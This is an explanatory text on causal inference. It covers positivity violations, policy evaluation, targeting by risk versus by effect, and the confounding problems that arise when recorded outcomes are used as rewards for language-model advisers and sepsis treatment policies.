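Many remedies replace the original question with one that the data can answer. Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, describe this as a trade-off between staying close to the original question and getting an answer, and advise researchers to make it systematically.

The simplest remedy is trimming, which discards people who were almost certain to be treated or almost certain not to be. Crump, Hotz and colleagues looked for the group whose average treatment effect researchers can estimate most precisely. They found that a good rule of thumb is to drop everyone with an estimated propensity score outside the range 0.1 to 0.9 (*Moving the Goalposts*, working paper; journal version titled *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects*, 2009).

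In the original ward, where doctors treat 95% of asthmatics, this rule discards every asthmatic and leaves an estimated benefit of 5 points for the other patients. But the 50 asthmatics at home were enough to show a benefit of 17 points for asthmatics, with an interval from about 5 to 29. Trimming would discard the ward's most important finding because it was less precise than the rest.

Overlap weights avoid a sharp cut-off. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, weight each person by the probability of receiving the opposite treatment. In the original ward, a treated asthmatic has a weight of 0.05 and an untreated one 0.95. No weight can exceed 1, and the groups in which doctors treat half the patients have the most influence.

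Overlap weighting estimates the average benefit for a mix of patients unlike those any hospital admits. In the ward, where half the patients have asthma, the true average benefit is 11 points. Overlap weights give 7.7 points when doctors treat 95% of asthmatics, 5.4 when they treat 99.5%, and 5.0 when they treat all of them. The estimate falls only because doctors treat more of the asthmatics, since the treatment works equally well in all three cases.

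Weighting becomes harder to interpret when treatment continues over several periods. *Propensity score weighting across counterfactual worlds* (McClean and Díaz, 2025) develops a weighted effect that isolates the difference between two courses of treatment, but no real policy could produce that effect. The paper also shows that if the two courses lead to patients with too little in common, the calculated effect can be zero even when the true effect is not. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that the treatment does nothing.

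Another approach asks about a small change in practice instead of an all-or-nothing rule. Kennedy proposed it in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions* (2017). The analyst multiplies everyone's odds of treatment by a number δ, which changes the propensity score from e to

δ · e / (δ · e + 1 − e).

Halving the odds of intensive treatment in the original ward would reduce the share of patients who receive it from 95% to 90.5% for asthmatics and from 20% to 11.1% for others. Among 1,000 asthmatics and 1,000 other patients, about 134 fewer in total would receive intensive treatment, and about eight more asthmatics and four more other patients would die. The estimate for asthmatics is fairly precise, with an interval from about two to 13 extra deaths.

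This method doesn't require positivity. If doctors treat every asthmatic, halving the odds of treatment still leaves every asthmatic treated, so the analyst never needs to know how they would fare at home. Such shifts also resemble many real policies. Bonvini and colleagues give the example of people on probation. Officials can't easily force them to attend mental health services, but help with transport might lead them to attend more often. The ward can't use this method to estimate what would happen if it sent all its asthmatics home.

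A hospital can also limit its question to the patients it currently sends home. D'Amour and colleagues note that estimating the average effect of treatment on untreated people requires only that similar people received treatment. A hospital that treats every asthmatic can therefore still learn whether to treat more of its other patients.

### How much can bounds settle?

An analyst who wants to keep the original question can report a range instead of a single estimate. Worst-case bounds, which the economist Manski proposed in 1990, replace each missing outcome with the lowest and then the highest possible value. In the ward that treats every asthmatic, 8% of asthmatics die with treatment, and anywhere from 0% to 100% might die if they were sent home. The effect of treatment therefore lies between a fall of 92 percentage points in the death rate and a rise of 8.

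Sending some asthmatics home doesn't narrow these bounds if the analyst doesn't assume exchangeability. When 5% go home, the effect can be anything from an 89-point fall to an 11-point rise, still a range of 100 points. If exchangeability holds for the other patients, the analyst needs the worst case only for asthmatics. In the ward that treats every asthmatic, the average effect then lies between a 48.5-point fall and a 1.5-point rise.

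A little medical knowledge can make such bounds useful. Suppose doctors are confident that asthmatics at home would die at least as often as other patients at home, 12% of whom die. Then treatment must lower asthmatics' death rate by at least 4 points. If the hospital considers a 2-point benefit worth the cost, it should keep treating them, even though it doesn't know the exact benefit.

*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) narrows the range by assuming that average outcomes change only gradually as features and treatments change. For example, suppose a hospital treats everyone over 85, and 25% of untreated patients aged 85 die. If the death rate without treatment changes by at most 2 points with each year of age, it must be between 19% and 31% at 88. The data can't establish the limit of 2 points, so the analyst should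 try several values. The assumption also doesn't help when the feature is yes-or-no, such as asthma, rather than graded, such as age.

Koo and colleagues applied their method to pesticide exposure among women in California's Salinas Valley. Exposures to five of the seven pesticide classes were highly correlated, so reducing one while leaving the others unchanged could create combinations that hardly any of the women had experienced. For one such reduction, an ordinary analysis and the bounded one led to different conclusions about whether the reduction would affect the risk of high blood pressure.

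### Filling the gap with a mechanism

Scientific knowledge about how a treatment works can also substitute for data on missing patients. *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) considers HIV trials that admit only patients whose count of CD4 immune cells is above or below a certain level. Infinitely many curves fit the trial data equally well but give different predictions for the patients left out. The paper uses an ordinary statistical model for patients in the range the trial covers. For the rest, it uses a mathematical model based on outside evidence, such as studies of how the body processes a drug.

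This requires the new assumption that the true answer lies within the range of mathematical models considered. *Transportability without positivity* (2023) tested an earlier version and found that it performed well unless the outside information was grossly wrong. The method's confidence intervals were wider than those from leaving people out, because they included uncertainty about the mathematical model. If that model always predicts the lowest or highest possible outcome, the method reproduces the worst-case bounds.

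*Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (Cao, 2026) applies the idea to GLP-1 drugs for obesity. Patients who lose a lot of weight early and have no side effects almost never stop at six months, so records can't show what stopping would do to them. But their weight before treatment helps estimate how strongly their appetite rises as they lose weight, and their weight during treatment helps estimate the drug's effect. Equations for the body's energy balance combine the two to predict what would happen if they stopped.

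Cao then lets the truth depart from the equations by a limited amount. If the limit is zero, the method can give a single prediction. Larger limits give a range of predictions, which widens to the worst-case bounds as the limit grows. In simulations, the data ruled out the exact equations every time, but the range contained the truth for every limit that the data did not rule out. Extrapolation without the equations was wrong by half a percentage point of weight loss.

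The simulation favours the method, because its patients followed the same equations with only a modest departure. Pneumonia is also a harder case, because an asthmatic's survival at home would depend on much more than energy balance.

### When nobody will withhold the treatment

An experiment can create the missing comparison. Cao cites trials that randomly assigned patients on weight-loss drugs to stop taking them. Those patients regained most of the lost weight within a year. In routine care, patients who stopped regained much less on average, partly because many restarted the drug or switched to another. The trials could therefore measure the effect of stopping for good, which ordinary records seldom capture.

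Cooper and colleagues objected on ethical grounds to randomising severely ill pneumonia patients, but a trial could include only patients whose doctors are unsure whether to send them home. Suppose the ward's doctors are unsure about 100 of every 1,000 asthmatics, all mildly ill, and send half of those 100 home at random. The ward again has 50 asthmatics at home, but each now has a known propensity score of one half and a weight of 2 instead of 20. The results apply only to mildly ill asthmatics, but these are the patients whose care the hospital is most likely to change.

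If no patient's treatment was in doubt, researchers may have to look to another time or place. The Dutch cancer centre that introduced proton therapy offered it only to patients whose predicted risk of swallowing problems would fall by more than 10 percentage points. This is a structural violation, since no patient who met the rule was supposed to receive photons. Meijerink and colleagues could still estimate the effect because similar patients had received photons before the rule existed. In their synthetic data, the older model's average prediction matched the outcomes of 207 later photon patients, though those patients had not qualified for protons. Hospitals with different rules can provide a similar comparison if their patients and other care are alike.

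Doctors treat most consistently when they are most certain that a treatment works, so records tend to contain the least evidence about the treatments with the best-established benefits. For example, no hospital will withhold insulin from a child with type 1 diabetes to collect the missing evidence. Doctors know what happens without insulin, both from physiology and from the years before it became available in 1922. A model trained only on modern records can't learn insulin's effect, so its developers have to supply it from outside knowledge or leave the decision to give insulin out of the model's scope.

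## Does choosing by effect beat choosing by risk?

Companies, hospitals and colleges that can help only some people usually start with those at highest risk. Researchers have compared this rule with choosing the people whose outcomes would change most with help, usually by reanalysing randomised experiments. Choosing by effect did better in most of these comparisons. But effects are hard to estimate, and in a large experiment on student-aid reminders, a simple rule based on forecasts did at least as well as a specialised model for estimating effects.

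### Scoring a rule that nobody has tried

A college that sent reminders at random can work out how a more selective rule would have performed. Suppose its trial covered 2,000 students, half like Ana and half like Ben, and it reminded a random half of each group. Reminders raised the share who filed on time from 10% to 12% among students like Ana and from 50% to 65% among students like Ben. The college now wants to know how many students would have filed on time if it had reminded only those like Ben.

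By chance, the trial treated 1,000 students exactly as that rule would have. They were the 500 Bens who got a reminder (325 filed) and the 500 Anas who didn't (50 filed). The estimated policy value is therefore 375 out of 1,000, or 37.5%. For a rule that reminds only the Anas, the matching students are the 500 reminded Anas (60 filed) and the 500 unreminded Bens (250 filed), which gives 31%. Reminding a random half of all students would give about 34%.

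If some people had a better chance of treatment than others, the analyst has to weight each matching person by the inverse of the chance of what happened to them. Let π(x) be 1 for people the rule would treat and 0 for everyone else. Then

E[Y(π(X))] = E[π(X) · T · Y / e(X) + (1 − π(X)) · (1 − T) · Y / (1 − e(X))].

In the 2018 round of the New York experiment, only 10% of students in one batch and 25% in another did not get the extra reminders. Each of these students therefore counts ten times in the first batch and four times in the second, which makes the estimates noisy. So Athey and colleagues compared their rules on the 2017 round, when half the students got no extra reminders. They also added predicted outcomes to the formula, much as the DR-learner does, to make the estimates more precise.

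### Uplift curves and rank-weighted effects

A college may not know in advance how many reminders it can afford. An uplift curve shows the policy value at every budget. To draw it, the analyst ranks the students and, for each fraction q, plots the filing rate that would result if the college reminded the top q of the ranking. Reminding students at random gives a straight line from the rate with no reminders to the rate with reminders for all. In the example, ranking the Bens first gives a curve that rises from 30% to 37.5% when half the students get reminders, then to 38.5% when all of them do.

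Marketers often use a version called the Qini curve, which plots the number of extra sales instead of the overall rate. The area between the curve and the random line summarises how good the ranking is. With the Bens first, the curve peaks at 3.25 percentage points above the line and the area is about 1.6 points. The curve falls below the line if the Anas come first, giving an area of −1.6 points.

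Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) proposed a more general measure, the rank-weighted average treatment effect. It starts from the difference between the average effect among the top-ranked people and the average effect among everyone:

TOC(q) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | top fraction q] − E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

TOC stands for "targeting operator characteristic". The rank-weighted effect averages TOC(q) over all values of q, using weights the analyst chooses. The uplift curve's height above the random line is q · TOC(q), so weighting by q gives the Qini area. Equal weights give more influence to the people at the very top of the list, which suits a programme with few places. If a ranking is unrelated to who benefits, TOC(q) is zero at every q, and so is any average of it. A rank-weighted effect clearly above zero is therefore evidence that the ranking puts people who benefit more ahead of those who benefit less.

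### Why a model shouldn't grade its own rule

Suppose a reminder raises every student's chance of filing by 6 percentage points, but a model's estimates for different kinds of students vary around 6 with a standard error of 4. The highest half of the estimates will average about 9.2 points, so a college that relies on them will expect about 50% more benefit than it gets. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Reweighting avoids the problem as long as the analyst tests the rule on students whose outcomes weren't used to build it.

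Many researchers instead train a second model on separate data and use it to estimate the outcomes that nobody observed. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that this can fail even when treatment was random and the models are accurate and well calibrated. Suppose a college has three equally large year groups, and a reminder adds nothing in the first year, 9 points in the second and 9 in the third. If both models fit a straight line to the effect across years, both estimate 1.5, 6 and 10.5 points. The college uses the first model to choose the third-years, and the second appears to confirm a benefit of 10.5 points when the truth is 9. More data wouldn't help, because both models would still have the same error. Flexible models have this problem too, because the methods that stop them overfitting pull their estimates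 towards zero where data are scarce.

Bastani and colleagues examined 55 papers published in *Management Science* over the past decade that reported gains from data-driven decisions. In 53 of them, the researchers scored their decision rules on outcomes predicted by a model, either the one that produced the rule or a separate one. Bastani and colleagues then simulated placing refugees in cities, under conditions where no rule could raise employment above what random placement achieved. Scoring rules on predicted outcomes still produced estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of refugee placement had reported gains of 22% to 75%.

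The published gains may still be real. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the refugee-placement teams produced new estimates that don't depend on a model's predictions, which also showed gains. With dozens of cities to choose from, however, few refugees will have gone by chance to the city that a new rule recommends, so reweighting can give a very imprecise estimate.

### Which students should get reminders?

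Athey and colleagues avoided the winner's curse by dividing the students into ten groups and ranking each group with models trained on the other nine. They then scored the rules by reweighting.

The experiment covered community college students in New York who had not renewed their aid application by February. The 2017 round had 25,167 students at three colleges, and the 2018 round had 40,638 at five. Students in the control group got the college's usual emails. From March to May, the others also got emails and texts that warned them about losing money, prompted them to plan and told them where to find help. In 2018 the extra messages raised the share who filed by the June deadline from 38% to 50%, about twice the gain of 2017. Athey and colleagues found no sign that the messages discouraged anyone from filing.

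They then asked what would have happened in 2017 if the colleges had sent the extra messages to only half the students, chosen using information available before the semester began.

| Students who get the messages | File on time | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0% |
| The half least likely to file | About 38.5% | Under a third |
| A random half | About 40% | 50% |
| The half with the largest effects, according to a causal forest | 41.2% | 68% |
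| The half most likely to file | About 41% | Over two thirds |
| The half with the largest effects, according to a simple model | About 42% | About 75% |
| All | About 43% | 100% |

Choosing the students least likely to file without a reminder, which many colleges would consider the natural rule, did much worse than choosing at random. Athey and colleagues think a text message works best on students who are already close to filing. Many of the others had left college. Once the colleges knew who was still enrolled, enrollment alone separated students with large effects from those with small effects about as well as the forest did.

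Since the half of students least likely to file accounts for under a third of the gain, the likelier half must account for more than two thirds. Targeting the likeliest filers first even beat the causal forest when the budget covered a large share of students. An analyst who had guessed that reminders help people who nearly file anyway could have skipped the effect model. But using the same forecast to target the least likely filers first was the worst rule in the table, and only the experiment showed which end of the list was right. In Fernández-Loría and Provost's advertising data, described earlier, likely buyers were the most persuadable too.

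The best rule combined a forecast with one number from the experiment. Athey and colleagues first predicted each student's chance of filing without the messages. They then assumed that the messages multiplied every student's odds of filing by the same amount, which they estimated from the experiment. Under that assumption, as in the earlier example of a treatment that halves the odds, the messages raise the chance of filing most for students in the middle of the range. A hybrid that combined the forecasts with the forest's estimates did about as well as this simple model or slightly worse.

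The forest's weakness was its noisy estimates. In a calibration test, a one-point difference between its estimates corresponded to a real difference of only 0.55 to 0.79 points, depending on the year and the data. Measured by the rank-weighted effect, its gain over random choice was significant in both 2017 comparisons but in only one of the two for 2018.

A trial can be large enough to measure an average effect but too small to compare effects between groups. If the average effect has a standard error of s, the estimate for each half of the sample has a standard error of √2 · s, and the difference between the halves has a standard error of 2s. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect. In the 2017 round, s was 0.6 points, so the standard error of the difference was about 1.2 points, small enough to confirm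 a gap of around five points between the half with smaller estimated effects and the other half. In a trial of 1,000 students, the standard error of the difference would have been about 6 points, too large to detect that gap.

Simulations based on the same students support this explanation. When Athey and colleagues made effects vary three times as much as the original estimates did, choosing with the forest worked better than choosing with the simple model. When they halved the number of students, the simple model's advantage grew in the simulations where effects varied little.

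The simple model's lead over the forest is still uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for their shares of the gain overlap, at 67% to 84% for the simple model and 60% to 77% for the forest. The researchers also tried several models, so the best one's result may be slightly inflated by the winner's curse. It is much clearer that the rule favouring unlikely filers fails. Even the best rule gave up about a quarter of the gain, and texts and emails are cheap, so a college that can send them to everyone should probably do so and save the ranking for scarcer help, such as appointments with an adviser.

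### Keeping customers

Phone companies and membership organisations often predict which customers will leave and send those customers an offer. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) found that the customers most likely to leave were not necessarily the best people to contact.

Ascarza used two field experiments to compare choosing customers by their risk of leaving with choosing them by their sensitivity to an offer. In one, a North American membership organisation added a gift to some of its renewal letters. In the other, a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. Ascarza estimated how each customer's response depended on their past behaviour. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*, choosing by sensitivity gave departure rates 4.1 to 8.7 percentage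 points lower than choosing by risk. In some cases, contacting the customers at highest risk made more of them leave.

Neither company ran the two rules side by side. Grewal (2019), in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*, explains that the comparison used simulations on the experiments' data. This is a sound way to score a rule if the outcomes come from customers whom the experiment happened to treat as the rule would have. A company would learn more, however, from a new trial that used each rule on a random group of customers.

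In an earlier experiment, a well-meant offer backfired badly. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016), in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, worked with a South American phone company whose customers were spending far more than their monthly plan covered. Based on their phone use over the previous three months, all 64,147 customers in the study would have paid less overall on a plan with a higher monthly fee. The company phoned a random 54,089 of them, recommended such a plan and offered $15 of extra credit a month for three months. It did not call the other 10,058.

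Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers in the group it phoned left the company, compared with 6.4% of the others. That is more than 1,900 extra departures. Ascarza and colleagues suggest that the call reminded people how much they had been overspending and made them realise switching was easy, so some looked at rival companies. Customers who rejected the offer were more likely than the control group to change plans later, which supports this explanation. A separate campaign at the same company, which offered discounted handsets by text, did not significantly raise departures, so contact alone probably wasn't the cause.

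Only 828 customers accepted the offer, and 5.9% of them left, a lower rate than in the control group. This difference doesn't show that the campaign succeeded, because customers chose whether to take the offer, and those already planning to leave had little reason to accept it.

The harm also varied between customers. The table shows four groups of about 2,565 each.

| Monthly use | Spending beyond the plan | Left without a call | Left after a call | Difference |
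|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | Low | 7.2% | 15.0% | +7.8 points |
| Erratic | High | 6.8% | 14.3% | +7.5 points |
| Steady | Low | 8.8% | 8.1% | −0.7 points |
| Steady | High | 7.5% | 9.3% | +1.8 points |

The company could have avoided most of the damage by leaving erratic users alone, but the call may not have helped anyone. The fall of 0.7 points among steady users with low extra spending has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the call may have done nothing for them or caused a few to leave.

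These data also show how a campaign can distort a risk model. In the control group, erratic users were only 0.6 points more likely to leave than steady ones. But the company phoned 84% of the customers, and the call drove away more of the erratic ones. If an analyst pooled both groups and ignored the call, the gap would be about 2.4 points. A risk model trained on those records would mark erratic users as much more likely to leave, and the company might respond by phoning them again.

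### Blood pressure and care management

Doctors face the same choice when they decide whose blood pressure to lower aggressively. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) reviews a 2023 comparison of two rules by Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa. They used the SPRINT trial, which had found that intensive treatment reduced the risk of cardiovascular disease by 25%. According to *Machine learning in hypertension*, they also used a second trial, ACCORD BP. The "high-risk" rule gave intensive treatment to everyone with a systolic blood pressure of at least 130, while the "high-benefit" rule gave it to everyone for whom a causal forest estimated a benefit.

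Treatment lowered the risk of cardiovascular disease by an average of 1.65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 2.84) under the high-risk rule and 9.36 points (8.33 to 10.44) under the high-benefit rule. Defining high risk by a cardiovascular risk score instead of by blood pressure gave a similar result.

The size of this difference calls for caution. If treatment cuts everyone's risk by about a quarter, a benefit of 1.65 points implies an untreated risk of 6.6%, which is believable. A benefit of 9.36 points implies an untreated risk of about 37%, in a group that wasn't selected for high risk. Either the relative benefit varies enormously between patients or the forest's estimates are too high. The winner's curse would inflate the average benefit in this way if the researchers averaged the forest's own estimates among the patients it had selected, and the review reports no check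 on held-out patients. The two rules may also treat different numbers of people, and a rule that treats fewer patients can have a larger average benefit and still prevent fewer heart attacks.

Inoue's other examples show more convincingly that risk and benefit can differ. One is a lottery-style experiment in Oregon with Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Coverage had no significant effect on blood pressure overall, but it seemed to lower blood pressure among people who had spent little or nothing on health care before. For depression, the largest benefits went to older people who already had extensive health problems. The people who gained most were therefore different for the two outcomes.

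*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) tested the two approaches in practice among 9,266 Medicaid patients in Washington State, all in the top 30% for predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. Community health workers, pharmacists and therapists offered these patients help with medicines, appointments, food and housing. One group of clinics continued to contact the highest-risk patients first, while the other switched to prioritizing those for whom a causal forest predicted the largest reduction in visits. Staff received a ranked list each month and didn't know which method had produced it.

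Only about a fifth of the patients in the top third of the list were the same under both methods. People with newer illnesses, unfilled prescriptions or recent trouble affording food ranked higher by benefit, while people with many chronic conditions and frequent past visits ranked higher by risk. After the switch, patients at the benefit-based clinics had 92.4 fewer acute visits per 1,000 member-months (95% confidence interval 72 to 113) than the expected 187.5.

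Halving visits by reordering a contact list would be remarkable, and there are reasons to doubt that the reordering explains all of it. Managers chose which clinics would switch, partly by the clinics' readiness, so those clinics may have differed from the rest in other ways that changed over the same months. Only about 31% of patients engaged with the service. Among them, the estimated reduction was 208.4 visits per 1,000 member-months, which would lower the average across all patients by only about 64. The remaining 28 in the overall reduction would have to come from patients who never met a care worker, though the confidence intervals are wide enough that chance could explain the mismatch. The forest was also trained on past patients who had or hadn't engaged, and people who accept help may do better for other reasons. All but one of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that provides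 the service and developed the ranking. A trial that assigned clinics at random would resolve much of this uncertainty.

### Early-warning systems in schools and colleges

Many schools and colleges use models to predict which students will drop out. Evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Liu and colleagues describe a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. They also cite an observational study of Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which suggested that the system had little or no effect on students' success.

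Neither study compares choosing by risk with choosing by effect. The Georgia State trial tested advising and data together, so the gain may have come mostly from the advisers, who might have done better or worse with a different list of students. In Wisconsin, the predictions may have identified students the schools had no effective way to help, or the study's weaker design may have missed a real benefit. To separate these explanations, a college would have to offer the same advising to students picked by risk in one random group and by estimated effect in another.

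Even a good effect model can't improve outcomes if staff don't follow its recommendations. In an earlier trial that Liu and colleagues cite, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended the job programme with the largest estimated effect for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

### What if the neediest people benefit less?

Choosing by effect gets the most out of a fixed budget only if every unit of benefit counts equally, and many people think some units should count more than others. Haushofer and colleagues (2022), who studied anti-poverty programmes, call choosing by risk targeting on "deprivation" and choosing by effect targeting on "impact".

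An organisation can give priority to need by valuing some people's gains more than others'. Suppose a cash grant would raise a poor family's yearly income from $500 to $600, and a better-off family's from $1,000 to $1,150, because the second family has a shop to invest in. The better-off family gains more dollars, but an extra dollar usually matters more to someone who has less, so economists often measure benefit as the change in the logarithm of income. On that scale the poor family gains 0.18 and the better-off family 0.14, so the poor family should get the grant. The organisation still has to estimate both effects, because if the grant raised the poor family's income by only $20, the better-off family would gain more even on this scale.

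The same reasoning shows how strongly a college would have to favor need to justify choosing by risk. A reminder adds 2 points to Ana's chance of filing and 15 to Ben's, so the college should choose Ana only if it values her filing at least 7.5 times as much as his. In the 2017 New York data, the messages added about 4 points for the half of students least likely to file and about 10 for the other half. Reminding the first half would make sense if the college valued an extra application from them about two and a half times as much as one from the others. Some people would accept that ratio, since students who miss out on aid may be the ones most likely to leave college without a degree. Others would not, and the college needs to know the effects before it can have that debate.

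Official guidance sometimes doesn't settle whether to choose by effect or by risk. Liu and colleagues quote advice on supervised release before trial to use the least restrictive conditions that will bring a defendant back to court, which depends on the effect of supervision. They also quote advice to spend limited resources on the people least likely to succeed, which depends on risk. A court can't follow both when supervision does little for high-risk defendants.

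The Washington clinics combined the two aims by limiting the programme to high-risk patients and then ranking them by expected benefit. This guarantees that help goes to people in some need, but it excludes anyone below the risk cut-off who would have gained a lot, and choosing the cut-off is again a judgement about fairness.

A small estimated effect also applies only to the help that the organisation tested. Inoue argues that finding high-risk people who gain little from a standard treatment can reduce inequality, if doctors then look for something that works better for them. Athey and colleagues likewise suggest developing different messages for students who respond weakly to the current ones. Students who have left college might need help re-enrolling before a reminder about aid is useful, and the college would need a new experiment to find out.

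## What goes wrong when observed outcomes become a reward?

People ask language models for advice about symptoms, debts and job applications, and a developer may want to train a model on how things turned out for them. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. Developers then train it further by reward. The model writes responses to a prompt, each response receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a second network that developers fit to people's judgements. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe the usual method, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. If r(x, a) is the score of response a to prompt x, the reward model assumes that

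P(a preferred to a′) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, a′)),

where σ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

A developer can use recorded outcomes instead of these judgements in three ways. The first is to fit a reward model to past conversations and their outcomes, then train the adviser to score highly on it. The second is to train the adviser to imitate only the past conversations that ended well. The third is to let the adviser answer real users and reward each response according to what followed. Reward models and imitation learn from past practice, so they can teach harmful advice for the same reasons that risk models do. Rewarding the adviser's own responses avoids most of these problems if the developer does it carefully.

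### An adviser that learns to say "wait"

Suppose a health advice service has records of 1,000 conversations, half about mild illnesses and half about serious ones. Its nurses told everyone with a mild illness to wait and everyone with a serious illness to see a doctor.

| Illness | Nurses' advice | Did well | Would have done well with the opposite advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Wait | 95% | 95% |
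| Serious | See a doctor | 70% | 40% |

The nurses' advice was good, and 825 of the 1,000 people did well. Suppose the nurses judged severity from people's voices on the phone, and the transcripts don't show how severe each case was. A reward model fitted to the transcripts will give "wait" a score of 0.95 and "see a doctor" a score of 0.70. An adviser trained on those scores will tell everyone to wait. The reward model predicts that 950 people will do well, but only 675 will, 150 fewer than under the nurses' advice.

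This is confounding, because severity affected both the advice and the outcome. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) draws the same distinction between text that is associated with good outcomes and text that causes them.

Recording severity in the transcripts removes the confounding but leaves a failure of positivity, because no nurse told a seriously ill person to wait. In the records, people with mild illness who were told to wait did well 25 percentage points more often than seriously ill people who were told to see a doctor. A simple reward model that adds one weight for severity and one for the advice can divide those 25 points between them in any way and still fit the records perfectly. A standard method of preventing overfitting, which keeps both weights small, would split them equally. The model would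 then predict that 82.5% of seriously ill people do well if they wait, compared with 70% if they see a doctor, when the true figure for waiting is 40%. A few seriously ill people told to wait, like the few asthmatics sent home from the invented ward, would be enough to expose the error, but only if the transcripts show severity.

### Learning to treat sepsis from survival records

Researchers have met both problems in intensive care. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the best doses are uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, describes a system, the AI Clinician, that learned doses from hospital records. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), it sorts patients' vital signs and test results into 750 states and chooses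 among 25 treatments, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The reward was 100 if a patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. The researchers used the records to estimate how each treatment changed a patient's chances of moving from one state to another, then calculated which treatment had the highest expected reward in each state.

Komorowski and colleagues reported that the system's choices had a reliably higher estimated value than the doctors'. They also found that deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the system recommended.

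Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, had already found reasons to doubt both kinds of evidence. The group, which included three of the AI Clinician's creators, trained similar policies on the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, and the policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest. Because doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively and many still die, the records contain many deaths after aggressive treatment and hardly any evidence about minimal treatment. The algorithm therefore overvalued minimal treatment. The invented adviser makes the same mistake when it tells seriously ill people to wait.

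The reweighting that scored the student-reminder rules becomes much less precise over a series of decisions, because each patient's weight is the product over all decisions of

(probability that the new policy gives the recorded treatment) / (probability that doctors gave it).

If the new policy always chooses one treatment in each state, a patient counts towards its score only if the doctors made the same choice as the policy at every decision. Even if doctors agreed with the policy in 70% of decisions, only about 1% of patients would match over 13 decisions, the average number in these data. In Gottesman and colleagues' test, an average of 25 patients out of 3,855 counted, and they had unusually short stays. Under one version of this method, the best policy was never to treat anybody. The only patients who counted for that policy had received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and they were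 less ill to begin with.

The finding about matching doses was just as weak. Gottesman and colleagues plotted death rates against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose each patient received. Death rates were lowest where the gap was zero, but the plots looked much the same for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses, and most of the recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest ones, so the patients with large gaps were mainly the sickest.

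In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that giving no drugs also scored better than the doctors in most of the AI Clinician's test runs. They built their own version using 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

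Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that a single patient treated by a different model is little evidence about theirs. They had excluded treatments that doctors rarely gave, and in 513 of the 750 states more than 5% of past decisions matched the recommended treatment. They agreed with Gottesman and colleagues about why giving no drugs scored highly, but argued that the same bias couldn't explain the AI Clinician's score because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. This shows that the system didn't simply learn to withhold drugs, but not that the patients whose treatment happened to match its recommendations were as ill as the rest. Both sides agreed that the system was not ready for patients, and Komorowski and colleagues called it a proof of concept that needed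 prospective testing.

In a simulation, researchers can calculate what would have happened under any policy, so they can find errors that hospital records can't reveal. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a simulation in which researchers hid patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the learning algorithm. The standard estimates of the learned policy's value were too high.

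### A language model for the same decisions

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) applies a language model to the same 25 treatments. The model first learns to imitate doctors, giving a probability for each treatment. At each decision, the system draws eight suggestions from this model. A separate network, trained on recorded survival, picks the suggestion with the highest estimated value, favoring those on which its two internal estimates roughly agree. Another language model then explains the choice but cannot affect it.

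Drawing suggestions from a model that imitates doctors keeps the system away from treatments that doctors never give, but it offers less protection against overusing treatments that they give occasionally. If doctors choose a treatment 10% of the time, at least one of eight suggestions will be that treatment 57% of the time. A value network that wrongly ranks it highest could therefore raise its use from 10% to 57%.

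Using 500 patients held out from training, Pei and colleagues estimated their system's value at 0.881 on a scale from −1 for death to 1 for survival, which was 0.214 higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). The scale discounts outcomes by 1% for each further decision, so a policy that saved everyone would score about 0.92. If the estimate were right, the system would cut deaths from 15% of patients to roughly 2%. It is hard to believe that better doses of fluids and vasopressors alone could prevent that many deaths.

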